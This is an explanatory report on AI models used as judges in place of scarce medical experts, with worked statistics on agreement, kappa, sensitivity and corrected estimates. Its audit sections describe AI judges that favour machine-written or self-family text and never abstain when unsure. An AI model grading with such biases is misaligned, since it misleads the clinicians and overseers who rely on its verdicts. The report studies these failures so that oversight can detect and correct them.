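# Who Vouches for AI Judgments That Stand In for Scarce Expert Review

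## How AI judgments come to replace expert ones

An AI judge is an AI system, usually a language model or a program that reads medical images, whose judgment is used in place of an expert's. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and public agencies turn to AI judges when they have far more cases than qualified people to review them. They usually justify this by having experts and the AI judge the same small sample of cases. If the two agree well enough, the AI judges the rest.

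Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarize patients' records for the next doctor. A bad summary can leave out a blood thinner or invent a diagnosis, so the hospital wants every summary graded safe or unsafe. Three specialists check 300 summaries against the underlying records and label them. A second language model, the AI judge, grades the same 300, and an analyst counts how often its grades match the specialists' labels. The match looks good, so over the following months the judge grades 20,000 more summaries, and specialists read almost none of them.

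The specialists' verdicts are called reference labels, and the 300 summaries that have both a reference label and an AI verdict form the calibration set. The test compares the two sets of verdicts. Release is the decision by the hospital or a regulator that the test result justifies using the AI judge on new cases. Afterwards, the hospital may send some of the 20,000 cases to specialists, and these form the audit sample. In sign-off, a named, qualified person takes responsibility for a decision, as when a doctor accepts a summary into the record. If a summary that the AI judge passed leads to an injury, liability rules determine who is legally responsible.

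The hospital is invented, but researchers have carried out the early steps in practice. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions about their surgery. For each of 1,285 exchanges, two physicians from a pool of three independently classified the chatbot's answer. They settled disagreements by discussion and brought in the third physician when needed. The team had tuned the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions and froze them before running the judge on the real exchanges. The process stopped at this testing, and the judge's verdicts did not affect patient care. The team recommends the judge as a monitoring aid, with physicians still reviewing uncertain and safety-sensitive exchanges.

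Other groups make their reference labels differently. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) at Stanford asked seven physicians whether each of 60 AI-written discharge summaries contained three key facts about the patient, and took the majority answer as the truth. The doctors who chose the key facts could start from a language model's suggestions. So even expert review may involve some AI input, though in this case the model influenced which facts were checked and not the physicians' answers.

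Sometimes a study can't directly compare the AI's scores with people's. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, collected ratings from nineteen participants at a London hospital trust and separately had a language model grade 103 summaries. The people and the model used partly different scoring criteria, so the team could not compare their scores directly. The model gave some summaries very low marks for completeness. The team read those summaries and found that the main fault was the absence of the patient's name after the first sentence, a grading quirk that a proper test of the model should catch.

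AI judges in healthcare are often validated with few human experts or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies of such judges. Thirteen used no experts, and the median among the rest was three. Only one study had reached production use.

### Why experts are the bottleneck

Expert review does not scale. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used 200 AI-written summaries that seven physicians had scored on a nine-part quality form. A physician took about ten minutes per summary, while the best AI judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

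At ten minutes per summary, one doctor would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years, to read the hospital's 20,000 summaries once. Three independent readings would take six working years in total. The AI judge would do the job for about $1,000. Labelling 300 summaries takes each specialist 50 hours, which a department can probably spare, and this is more or less why calibration sets are the size they are.

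Checking in finer detail takes even more expert time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called VeriFact, in which three clinicians checked 13,290 separate statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. The work took 1,618 clinician hours.

Those hours come from a workforce that is already short-staffed in some specialties. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the United Kingdom had 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed. Demand for complex imaging grew by 9% in 2024–25, while the workforce grew by 4.3%. According to *UK Radiology Workforce Gap Widens*, the shortfall is more than 2,300 full-time doctors and will reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes.

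AI adds to the reviewing load as well as relieving it, because somebody ought to check every machine-written summary. Researchers have responded quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted seven studies of language-model judges in healthcare from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### Grading, deciding and proposing

"Using an AI judge" can mean three different things, and people can easily gather evidence for one and then use it to justify another.

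The judge may grade another AI's output. The hospital averages the 20,000 grades to learn whether its AI summary writer is good enough, or whether the new version beats the old one. Most of the healthcare research is about grading. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), for instance, used GPT-5.1 to determine, for many model answers, whether a clinician's argument had changed the model's final diagnosis. One clinician with at least five years' experience had checked the judges first.

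A grader can get a fair number of individual cases wrong and still be useful if its errors in the two directions roughly cancel. They did at the Mayo Clinic, where physicians rated 72.2% of the chatbot's answers correct and the judge rated 71.1% correct, although the two disagreed about 85 answers.

The judge may also decide cases itself. A summary that passes goes into the record and one that fails goes back, without a person reviewing the decision. Each of those 85 disagreements then matters individually. In 35 of them, the judge passed an answer that the physicians considered wrong, and its average accuracy would not help a patient who acted on such an answer. Insurance denials issued without a doctor's review and exam grades that no examiner has seen are also decisions of this kind.

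Some AI systems make judgments without anyone calling them judges. In the MedJUDGE review, Li and colleagues call these systems hidden judges. Their examples are safety filters that block a model's answers and routing programs that choose which system handles a patient's question. None of the 49 studies they reviewed had audited a hidden judge.

Or the judge may propose a verdict that a person signs. The doctor opens a summary, sees that the judge has passed it, and accepts it. The decision is formally the doctor's, but how much the signature adds depends on whether the doctor would have caught what the judge missed. Because of automation bias, people tend to accept a machine's verdict even when their own judgment should have corrected it.

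A hospital can go from using an AI judge to grade summaries to letting it decide which ones are safe, without changing any code, if someone stops sending the passed summaries to a reader. The test on 300 summaries stays the same, but an unsafe summary that the judge misses, which used to change an average slightly, now reaches a patient's doctor without a reader having checked it. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) make a related argument, based on German hospital documents, that the threshold for using a judge should depend on how its errors would change the decisions that follow. They concluded that the judges they tested could not safely substitute for experts.

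### What 96% agreement can hide

Suppose the hospital pays for a larger test, in which specialists label 1,000 summaries and find 50 unsafe. The judge flags 20 of those 50 and also flags 10 summaries that the specialists consider safe.

| | Specialists: unsafe | Specialists: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge passes | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

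The judge and the specialists agree on 20 + 940 = 960 summaries, or 96%. This rate mostly reflects the 950 safe summaries, because prevalence, the share of all cases that truly have the property in question, is only 5% here. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, uses the same prevalence to show that a test that calls every case negative is still 95% accurate. The judge's rate is only one percentage point higher.

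Two other numbers separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe summaries that the judge flags, here 20 out of 50, or 40%, so it misses 60% of them. Specificity is the share of safe summaries that it passes, here 940 out of 950, or 98.9%, so it almost never flags a safe one.

Kappa is a popular attempt to repair the agreement figure by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

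$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.96. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the specialists each gave verdicts at random but at their actual rates. The judge calls 3% of summaries unsafe and the specialists 5%, so by chance both would say "unsafe" in 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 of cases and both would say "safe" in 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215. $P_e$ is the sum, 0.923. Kappa is then 0.037 / 0.077, or about 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is what the rubber stamp would score.

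A kappa of 0.48 is a better warning than the 96% figure, but readers can't tell from it that the judge misses 60% of the unsafe summaries. Biswas gives an example of two tests that both have a kappa of 0.45, although one misses 30% of the bad cases and the other misses 1%. Kappa also changes with the proportion of cases that are bad. The same test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, has a kappa of 0.40 when 10% of cases are bad and 0.71 when 60% are.

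For this reason the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, discourages developers from relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls for the full table, with sensitivity and specificity side by side.

Real AI judges show the same problem. Pakull and colleagues had six language models look for clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. The models caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The setup that caught 90% had the lowest score on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa (about 0.52, against a median of 0.84), so a hospital choosing a judge by that score would have rejected the one that missed the fewest errors. Its score was presumably low because it also raised many false alarms.

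It also helps to check which outcome a study counts as "positive". Collaco and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity of 94.6% is the share of correct answers that the judge passed, and their specificity of 90.2% is the share of incorrect answers that it rejected.

All of these figures are calculated as if the specialists' labels were correct, which they may not be. The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. An expert panel can construct one, but the agency wants the panel to do so independently of the new test's results. Developers who compare a test with anything weaker should report only "percent agreement", since "two tests could agree and both be wrong." Whether three specialists reading summaries amount to a reference standard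 is a matter of professional opinion that can't be settled by a table of counts.

If the proportions in the table hold for the 20,000 new summaries, about 1,000 of them are unsafe. The judge flags 600 summaries, 400 of them correctly, and passes the other 19,400. Specialists who review only the flagged summaries will never see the 600 unsafe ones that the judge passed.

### Who has evidence, who checked, who is liable

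A senior doctor who checks a summary against the patient's record and signs it is vouching for it in every ordinary sense. The same person has grounds for believing the summary is right, has checked it, and will have to answer for it if it is wrong. An AI judge separates these three things, and much of the confusion about whether "someone" stands behind its verdict comes from assuming they still go together.

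When the judge passes summary number 14,000, the analyst's evidence that the verdict is right comes from other summaries. At the rates in the table, about 97% of passed summaries are safe, which is a reason to expect this one to be safe. This is much weaker evidence than knowledge of this patient's record, and it holds only while the new summaries resemble the labelled ones.

Only a machine checks an answer that falls outside the audit sample. Genovese and colleagues warn of AI systems certifying one another without human oversight, and the danger grows when a chatbot and its judge run on closely related models. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot is likely to share its gaps in knowledge, and can pass an error because both lack the fact needed to catch it. In the Mayo Clinic study, the chatbot and its judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the judge could also consult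 an independent store of approved clinical guidance.

Liability might fall on the doctor who signed, who may have neither seen the test results nor opened the record, on the hospital that released the judge, or on the company that sold it. One common answer is to require a person to make the final check. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management* says hospitals should not use AI-written summaries without clinician verification, audit trails and clear accountability for the final document. The same clinician would then see the evidence, check the summary and be liable for it. But if clinicians took the verification seriously, each summary would again take ten minutes of their time, which the judge was meant to save. Research on AI judges gives hospitals little help with the legal side of this choice, since none of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review dealt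 with liability.

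## How closely AI judges agree with experts

An AI judge's rate of agreement with a specialist is hard to interpret without knowing how often specialists agree with each other on the same cases. Agreement on 85% of cases may be poor, or it may be about what a second specialist would achieve.

Physicians do not always agree with each other on whether a medical answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark AI-written answers to German medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. Each answer was a word or a short phrase, and the physicians could see a reference answer, but the average pair agreed on only 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61.

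Some arithmetic shows what this does to a judge's score. Suppose an expert's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is right with probability $a$, the judge's verdict is right with probability $j$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = aj + (1-a)(1-j)$$

If two experts are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, they agree on 82% of cases, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that is never wrong agrees with either expert on 90%, since it disagrees whenever the expert is wrong. A judge that agrees with an expert on more than 90% of cases must be repeating some of that expert's mistakes.

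In this example, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with the expert labels is 90%, the accuracy of those labels. A good judge can therefore exceed the 82% agreement between experts, which researchers often treat as the ceiling. Nobody can determine the accuracy of the labels from an agreement table.

In two large medical tests, AI judges agreed with experts about as much as experts agreed with each other. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle health conversations, physicians and a model decide whether a reply meets a written criterion. MedJUDGE, a review of 49 studies by Li and colleagues, reports that physicians agreed with each other at 0.57 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that the model agreed with physicians at 0.57 to 0.71. For MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models, the review gives intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation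 in scores comes from the things scored rather than from who scored them. These were 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between a jury of models and the clinicians. When clinicians disagree this much, 0.47 doesn't show whether the jury is good or bad, since a jury as inconsistent as the clinicians could get a similar result.

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared how eleven language models and eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of heart risk under European guidelines. Three senior cardiologists set the reference labels, after initially disagreeing about three patients. Agreement with those labels, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes big misses more than small ones, was 0.69 for the best model, GPT-4o, and 0.52 for the clinicians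 taken together. With only 30 patients, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the study can't establish that the model was better.

Agreement higher than the clinicians' 0.52 was possible, though. For 20 of the patients, the guidelines prescribe a formula. The team used a spreadsheet to apply it to the blood pressures, cholesterol values and other facts that each model had extracted from the notes, and got kappas of 0.85 to 0.90 on those patients. The models had read the notes well but made mistakes in the calculation. Some of the clinicians' disagreement presumably came from calculation mistakes too. When experts disagree because a case is ambiguous, no judge can do much better, but when they disagree because they miscalculate, a judge that only matches them is making errors that a spreadsheet could prevent.

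### Comparing a judge with a panel

Most studies take their labels from several experts, which makes the labels more accurate but complicates comparing an AI judge with a single expert. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. A fourth expert or an AI judge of the same quality would agree with that majority on 88% of cases, but with any one of the experts on only 82%. A researcher who compared the judge's 88% agreement with the panel to the experts' 82% agreement with each other would wrongly conclude that the judge had outperformed the experts.

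Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best of nine AI judges, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the full panel, close to a typical physician. This comparison is fairer than using the physicians' pairwise figure of 0.61, which would have made the same judge look clearly better than the physicians. However, overlapping confidence intervals on 200 questions don't prove that the judge and a typical physician are equivalent. The weakest judge, a small model, scored 0.327.

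### When the reference label is wrong

When an AI judge disagrees with a reference label, the disagreement counts as the judge's error even if the label is wrong. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, show how often this could happen with labels from ordinary hospital records. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals and rejected the treating doctors' diagnosis in 137 of them. The true error rate on the wards was probably lower, since the team had chosen about half the cases because AI diagnoses disagreed with the ward's. Still, using the ward diagnoses as reference labels would have counted many disagreements as AI errors even though specialists had rejected the ward's diagnosis.

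The specialists made mistakes too. In one case, a panel marked an AI diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list. In another, the panel's low safety score reflected the patient's age, which the AI judges had not received. An agreement table counts both cases as failures by the AI judges to spot a dangerous diagnosis, even though the judges were right in the first.

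Sending the disagreements back to the experts finds bad labels, but it also biases the test. Re-examining only the disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it, because cases in which the expert and the judge made the same mistake still count as agreements. A fair re-examination has to include a sample of the agreements.

The problem gets worse as AI systems overtake the people who supply the labels. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on October 22, of the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians. Both diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures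 were 80% and 47%.

If the physicians' own diagnoses had been the reference labels, a system that diagnosed every case correctly would have agreed with them on 36% of the hard cases. A system that shared their errors would have scored higher. This gap between agreement and accuracy is visible only because the cases had known answers.

These physicians were generalists, and a panel of the right specialists would have been a better comparison. Diagnosing a patient is also a different task from judging someone else's diagnosis. But when a question can be checked later, such as whether a patient had cancer, agreement with doctors is becoming a poor test of an AI judge, and researchers would do better to use biopsies, follow-up and outcomes. Other questions can't be checked this way because they are matters of professional opinion, such as whether a discharge summary leaves out something the next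 doctor needs and, to a large extent, how to grade a liver biopsy. For these, agreement with experts remains the best test available, even if the judge may have more medical knowledge than they do.

### Where judges do well

The strongest results in favor of AI judges come from narrow tasks with written rules. In the Mayo Clinic study of a chatbot for surgical patients, Collaco and colleagues had physicians and an AI judge sort each exchange into one of four classes, based on whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot handled it properly. The judge followed the same decision steps as the physicians and chose the same class in 93.1% of the 1,285 exchanges (kappa 0.852). When it rejected an answer they had accepted, half the time it was because the answer didn't address the patient's exact question, for instance about timing. That standard is stricter than the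 physicians', and patients might prefer it.

The 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients, and exchanges with the same patient tend to resemble each other. The study calculated its confidence interval of 91.7% to 94.5% as if the exchanges were independent, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Judges have also done well at scoring summaries, a looser task. Collaco and colleagues cite a study by Croxford and colleagues in which the best judge's scores for summaries of patient records had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with physicians' scores. Replacing a physician with the judge did not significantly change the reliability of the scoring form. Pakull and colleagues cite a similar result for checking single statements against a patient's record, in which an AI system agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between any two clinicians was 88.5%. The panel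 effect described above may explain some of that gap.

The most ambitious of these results comes from South Africa. Rouillard and colleagues had a jury of three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) score diagnoses from 1 to 5 for correctness, reasoning and safety. The jury's raw scores were consistently lower than the specialists' and matched them exactly in only 20% to 32% of cases. But the jury ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the specialists did, so the team could correct its scores with isotonic regression. This method uses cases that specialists have scored to estimate which specialist score usually goes with each jury score, and it never converts a higher jury score into a lower corrected one.

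A second panel of specialists re-scored 30 of the diagnoses. On those 30, the corrected jury agreed with the first panel at least as closely as the second panel did on every measure the team used. The team also counted a severe error whenever the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another rater scored it at least three points safer. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the second panel on 16.7%. The second figure is very uncertain because only nine diagnoses in the whole study drew a severe error from any rater, and the second panel scored only two of those nine.

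The jury also had a large advantage over most AI judges because it was given the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as an answer key. It compared each new diagnosis with the specialists' answer for the same patient. This saves a lot of work when a hospital wants to compare ten AI systems on the same 300 patients, because the specialists write each key only once. The jury can't use this method to check diagnoses for the next 20,000 patients, because they have no answer key.

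### The University Hospital Essen audit

In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues at University Hospital Essen examined what would change if an AI judge took the experts' place. They used four collections of German hospital documents that clinicians had already rated, and tested six language models in three formats. For each format, they then replaced the experts' verdicts with those of a judge that had matched the experts well.

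| Format | Documents | Effect of replacing the experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports; 97 nursing summaries | 57.2% of scores moved to another category (48.5–64.8%) |
| Choose the better of two | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | 41.7% of winners changed (26.9–58.4%) |
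| Find harmful errors | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed (5–18%) |

The 57.2% sounds worse than it is, because it counts a shift from 4 to 5 the same as a shift from 1 to 5. A bigger concern for a hospital is that the shifts mostly went one way. On the report summaries, the judge scored succinctness 1.31 points too high, accuracy 0.66 points too high, and thoroughness about half a point too low.

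Standard agreement scores barely reflected any of this. On the same report summaries, the judges' overall agreement with the experts was as high as 0.87 on a scale that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement. An analyst can statistically correct an average for this kind of bias only if the bias is steady, but in Essen the judge rated usefulness too high on the medical reports and too low on the nursing summaries.

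For the discharge summaries, the team showed the AI judges each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of the votes changed when the order was reversed, a fault called position bias. The judges also showed identity bias, a preference that depends on who or what wrote the text. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the machine-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The substitute judge chose the machine-written summary in 33.7% of comparisons and never called a tie.

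One of the six judges had written the AI summaries, but other judges shifted towards them even more strongly, so a model recognizing its own writing is unlikely to be the full explanation. Pakull and colleagues conclude that language models share a preference for the surface features of machine-written prose. A hospital that used such a judge to decide whether AI summaries had become as good as its doctors' would get an answer biased towards yes. With only 35 pairs, though, the true share of pairs whose winner changed could be anywhere from about a quarter to over half.

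The 10.2% miss rate is probably the most optimistic number in the table. It comes from the setup with the best detection rate of all those tried on the same letters, and a setup chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new material.

When the team compared the spread of the judges' scores with that of the experts', the two differed most on documents about which the experts were unanimous. If that is right, disagreement among experts can't fully explain why judges disagree with them. But this measure penalizes judges more on unanimous cases, because any departure from a single agreed score counts heavily. Measured by average distance from the experts' middle score, the judges did slightly better on cases where the experts agreed. The safest conclusion is that the judges made many mistakes on clear cases, though not necessarily more than on other cases.

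None of the usual remedies worked in every case. Giving the judges the detailed rules that human raters had trained on made their scores worse. Worked examples improved most judges' scoring but lowered one judge's performance in error detection by 14.8 percentage points. Having three models vote produced no measurable improvement.

The audit covered only open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own machines. The team left out the strongest commercial models because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside servers. All six judges date from 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the documents came from a single hospital. The 41.7% error rate should therefore concern a German hospital that has to choose among such models, but it can't be generalized to all AI judges.

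### Judges that are never unsure

The German exam study also measured how often raters abstained, which agreement scores leave out. Philipp and colleagues built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 questions with five AI-written answers each, and let raters abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Physicians abstained more as the questions got harder, with the typical physician abstaining on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two AI judges that came closest to the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, each gave 19,000 verdicts and never abstained.

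A hospital that plans to send its judge's doubtful cases to a doctor would get none from either of these judges. Abstaining does not by itself show that a judge is good, since the two weakest judges in the study abstained most. The instructions also asked about missing expertise, which may be an odd question to put to a language model. Nobody has checked whether the answers on which physicians abstained are the ones the judges got wrong. A judge might express doubt more usefully as a probability, but a developer would have to build and test that feature, and a high kappa does not show that anyone has done so.

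MedQADE also found that four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Part of this gap may be leniency rather than favoritism, because a judge that rates every answer generously would show it too. Rouillard and colleagues tested their jury for favoritism and found almost none, at most 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The results may differ because their jurors were much larger models or because the task was different. A hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own judge.

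### Agreeing and both being wrong

Suppose that neither a hospital's AI summary writer nor its AI judge has learned that patients must stop a new drug three days before an operation. The writer leaves the drug out of a summary because nothing marks it as important. The judge checks for missing information, finds none and passes the summary, so in every such case the two systems agree and are both wrong.

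Li and colleagues call this shared ignorance in the MedJUDGE review. It can affect any models trained on much the same text, and the review expects it to be worst for rare diseases and for patients whom English-language academic medicine seldom describes. The review argues that standard agreement measures cannot detect the problem. That is true when AI systems are compared with each other, but not when experts supply the labels, because a specialist who knows about the drug will mark the summary unsafe, showing that both models are wrong.

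A specialist can catch a fault only if it appears in the summaries they review. If it affects one summary in 500, a calibration set of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no examples, while the next 20,000 summaries will contain about 40. Experts can also have blind spots, and when they miss a fault, their labels agree with both the summary and the AI judge.

Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong with probability $p$ and err independently, their majority is wrong with probability

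$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three judges each err with probability $p$ = 0.15, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time, less than half the error rate of one judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the vote is wrong about 11% of the time, and if they always err together, it is no more accurate than one judge. Li and colleagues took the 0.6 from a finding that two language models choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. That rate is not a correlation, so the 11% is only an illustration.

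The South African jury gives some evidence that AI judges make mistakes on the same cases, though from very few cases. On eight diagnoses, at least one of its three models made a severe safety error, and on five of those at least two did. Rouillard and colleagues found that the jury's severe error rate was no lower than that of its best single member. The three models came from three different companies, which suggests that buying the judge from a different supplier than the chatbot, though sensible, doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

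### How little checking most judges get

Few studies are this careful. In the MedJUDGE review, Li and colleagues found a shortage of human experts across 49 studies, and 36 of those studies had not tested their judge for any bias. Three tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two tested whether the judge favored its own output, and one tested whether it preferred long answers. None checked whether the judge would give the same verdicts months later, although companies often update their models without notice. In 27 studies, every judge was a GPT model from OpenAI.

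A different team, also led by a researcher named Li, reviewed 134 studies and was more hopeful, describing agreement between judges and experts as moderate to strong in many settings. In the 13 studies for which the team compares simple agreement rates, the median was 83% (range 66% to 96%). In ten studies with a kappa, the median was 0.78 (range 0.59 to 0.88).

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the larger one summarizes how judges scored in studies that measured agreement, while the smaller one counts how many studies carried out each kind of check. Each median in the larger review is based on about a tenth of its studies. Researchers are also probably more willing to report high agreement than low, which would mean the medians overstate agreement.

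Some definitions of agreement are also generous. The larger review mentions a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which presents a system that writes reports on rare diseases, tested its judge on ten hospital cases. It counted a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale, and they agreed on factual accuracy in 23 of 30 comparisons. Under that rule, a judge that always gave an 8 would agree with any clinician whose score was 6 or higher. The paper nevertheless treats the result as support for using its AI judges in large-scale comparisons.

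Good agreement in one setting may not carry over to the next. *HealMed* (2026) used a single AI judge to score medical answers in three Asian languages and compared its scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers per language. On a concordance scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. The larger review found a similar drop within one task. Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 once the researchers had altered the concepts.

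MedJUDGE, the proposal the smaller review is named after, would set minimum standards for AI judges. It sorts their uses into three levels of risk: research and teaching, work that a person verifies, and decisions that directly affect patients. At every level, a judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers changes, and should barely depend on the answers' length. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the system it judges. Under the proposal, hospitals would keep adding experts until each new one changes the agreement score by less than about 0.05, rather than use a fixed number. The riskiest uses would need specialists from several institutions.

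These are sensible demands, and most published judges would not meet them. The numerical limits are much less well supported, and Li and colleagues present them as starting points that still need testing. For the lowest level of risk, the proposal allows a chain of judges to be wrong up to 30% of the time, because physicians in HealthBench agreed with each other at best 73% of the time and so disagreed about 27% of the time. This reasoning confuses how often two experts disagree with how often each is wrong. By the formula at the start of this section, two equally good experts who agree on 73% of yes-or-no verdicts are each wrong about 16% of the time, roughly half of what the limit allows.

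## What a few hundred expert labels can support

Suppose the hospital replaces its AI judge with a much better one, which flags 90% of unsafe summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If 2% of the 20,000 new summaries are unsafe, the judge flags 360 of the 400 unsafe summaries. It also flags 5% of the 19,600 safe ones, which adds 980 false alarms. In total it flags 1,340 summaries, or 6.7%. A manager who mistook the flagged rate for the unsafe rate would overestimate the problem more than threefold.

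The hospital can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe summaries and $p$ the share that the judge flags. Flags come from unsafe summaries that the judge catches and from safe ones that it gets wrong:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

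The corrected rate here is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges.

With these error rates, the raw rate is too high when fewer than a third of the summaries are unsafe and too low when more than a third are, because misses then outnumber false alarms. It also understates improvements. If a new summary writer cut the unsafe share from 4% to 2%, the raw rate would fall only from 8.4% to 6.7%.

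### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice the hospital has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from its calibration set. If that set is a random sample of 300 summaries, about six of them will be unsafe and 294 safe. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty, in which $N$ is the number of judged cases and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe cases in the calibration set:

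$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

For the hospital, this gives a 95% margin of about three percentage points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Over 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term. With the same 6.7% flag rate, 0.8% of summaries would be unsafe if the true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, and 3.1% would be if it were 96%.

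The hospital could ignore the judge and count the unsafe summaries among the 300. That estimate has a margin of about 1.6 points, roughly half as wide as the corrected estimate's. With only six unsafe cases, all these margins are approximate. So a judge that is right on 95% of cases, run on 20,000 summaries and properly corrected, can give the hospital a less precise estimate than the specialists' labels alone. Lee and colleagues show when their corrected estimate beats human labels alone, and a hospital should do this calculation before it pays for the judge.

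### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two sources is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The analyst takes the judge's average over all the new cases and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the calibration set:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{expert}_j - \text{judge}_j\right)$$

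Each verdict is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If the specialists find six unsafe summaries among the 300 and the judge flags 20, the specialists' verdicts are on average 14/300, or 4.7 points, lower than the judge's. Subtracting 4.7 points from the judge's rate of 6.7% gives an estimate of 2%. The method doesn't require a model of why the judge errs, and it works for scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

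This basic version also does worse than the labels alone in the hospital's case, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, because the differences between judge and expert vary more than the experts' verdicts do. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes the standard remedy, in which the analyst starts from the experts' average and shifts it according to whether the calibration set happened to contain a higher or lower share of flagged cases than the full 20,000. A weight between 0 and 1 controls the size of the shift. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts', and for the hospital it is about 0.26.

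With that weight, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, below the 1.6 from the labels alone. Without any judge, 386 expert labels would have given the same margin. The judge's 20,000 verdicts therefore add as much precision as about 86 more specialist reviews, which would take one doctor about 14 hours.

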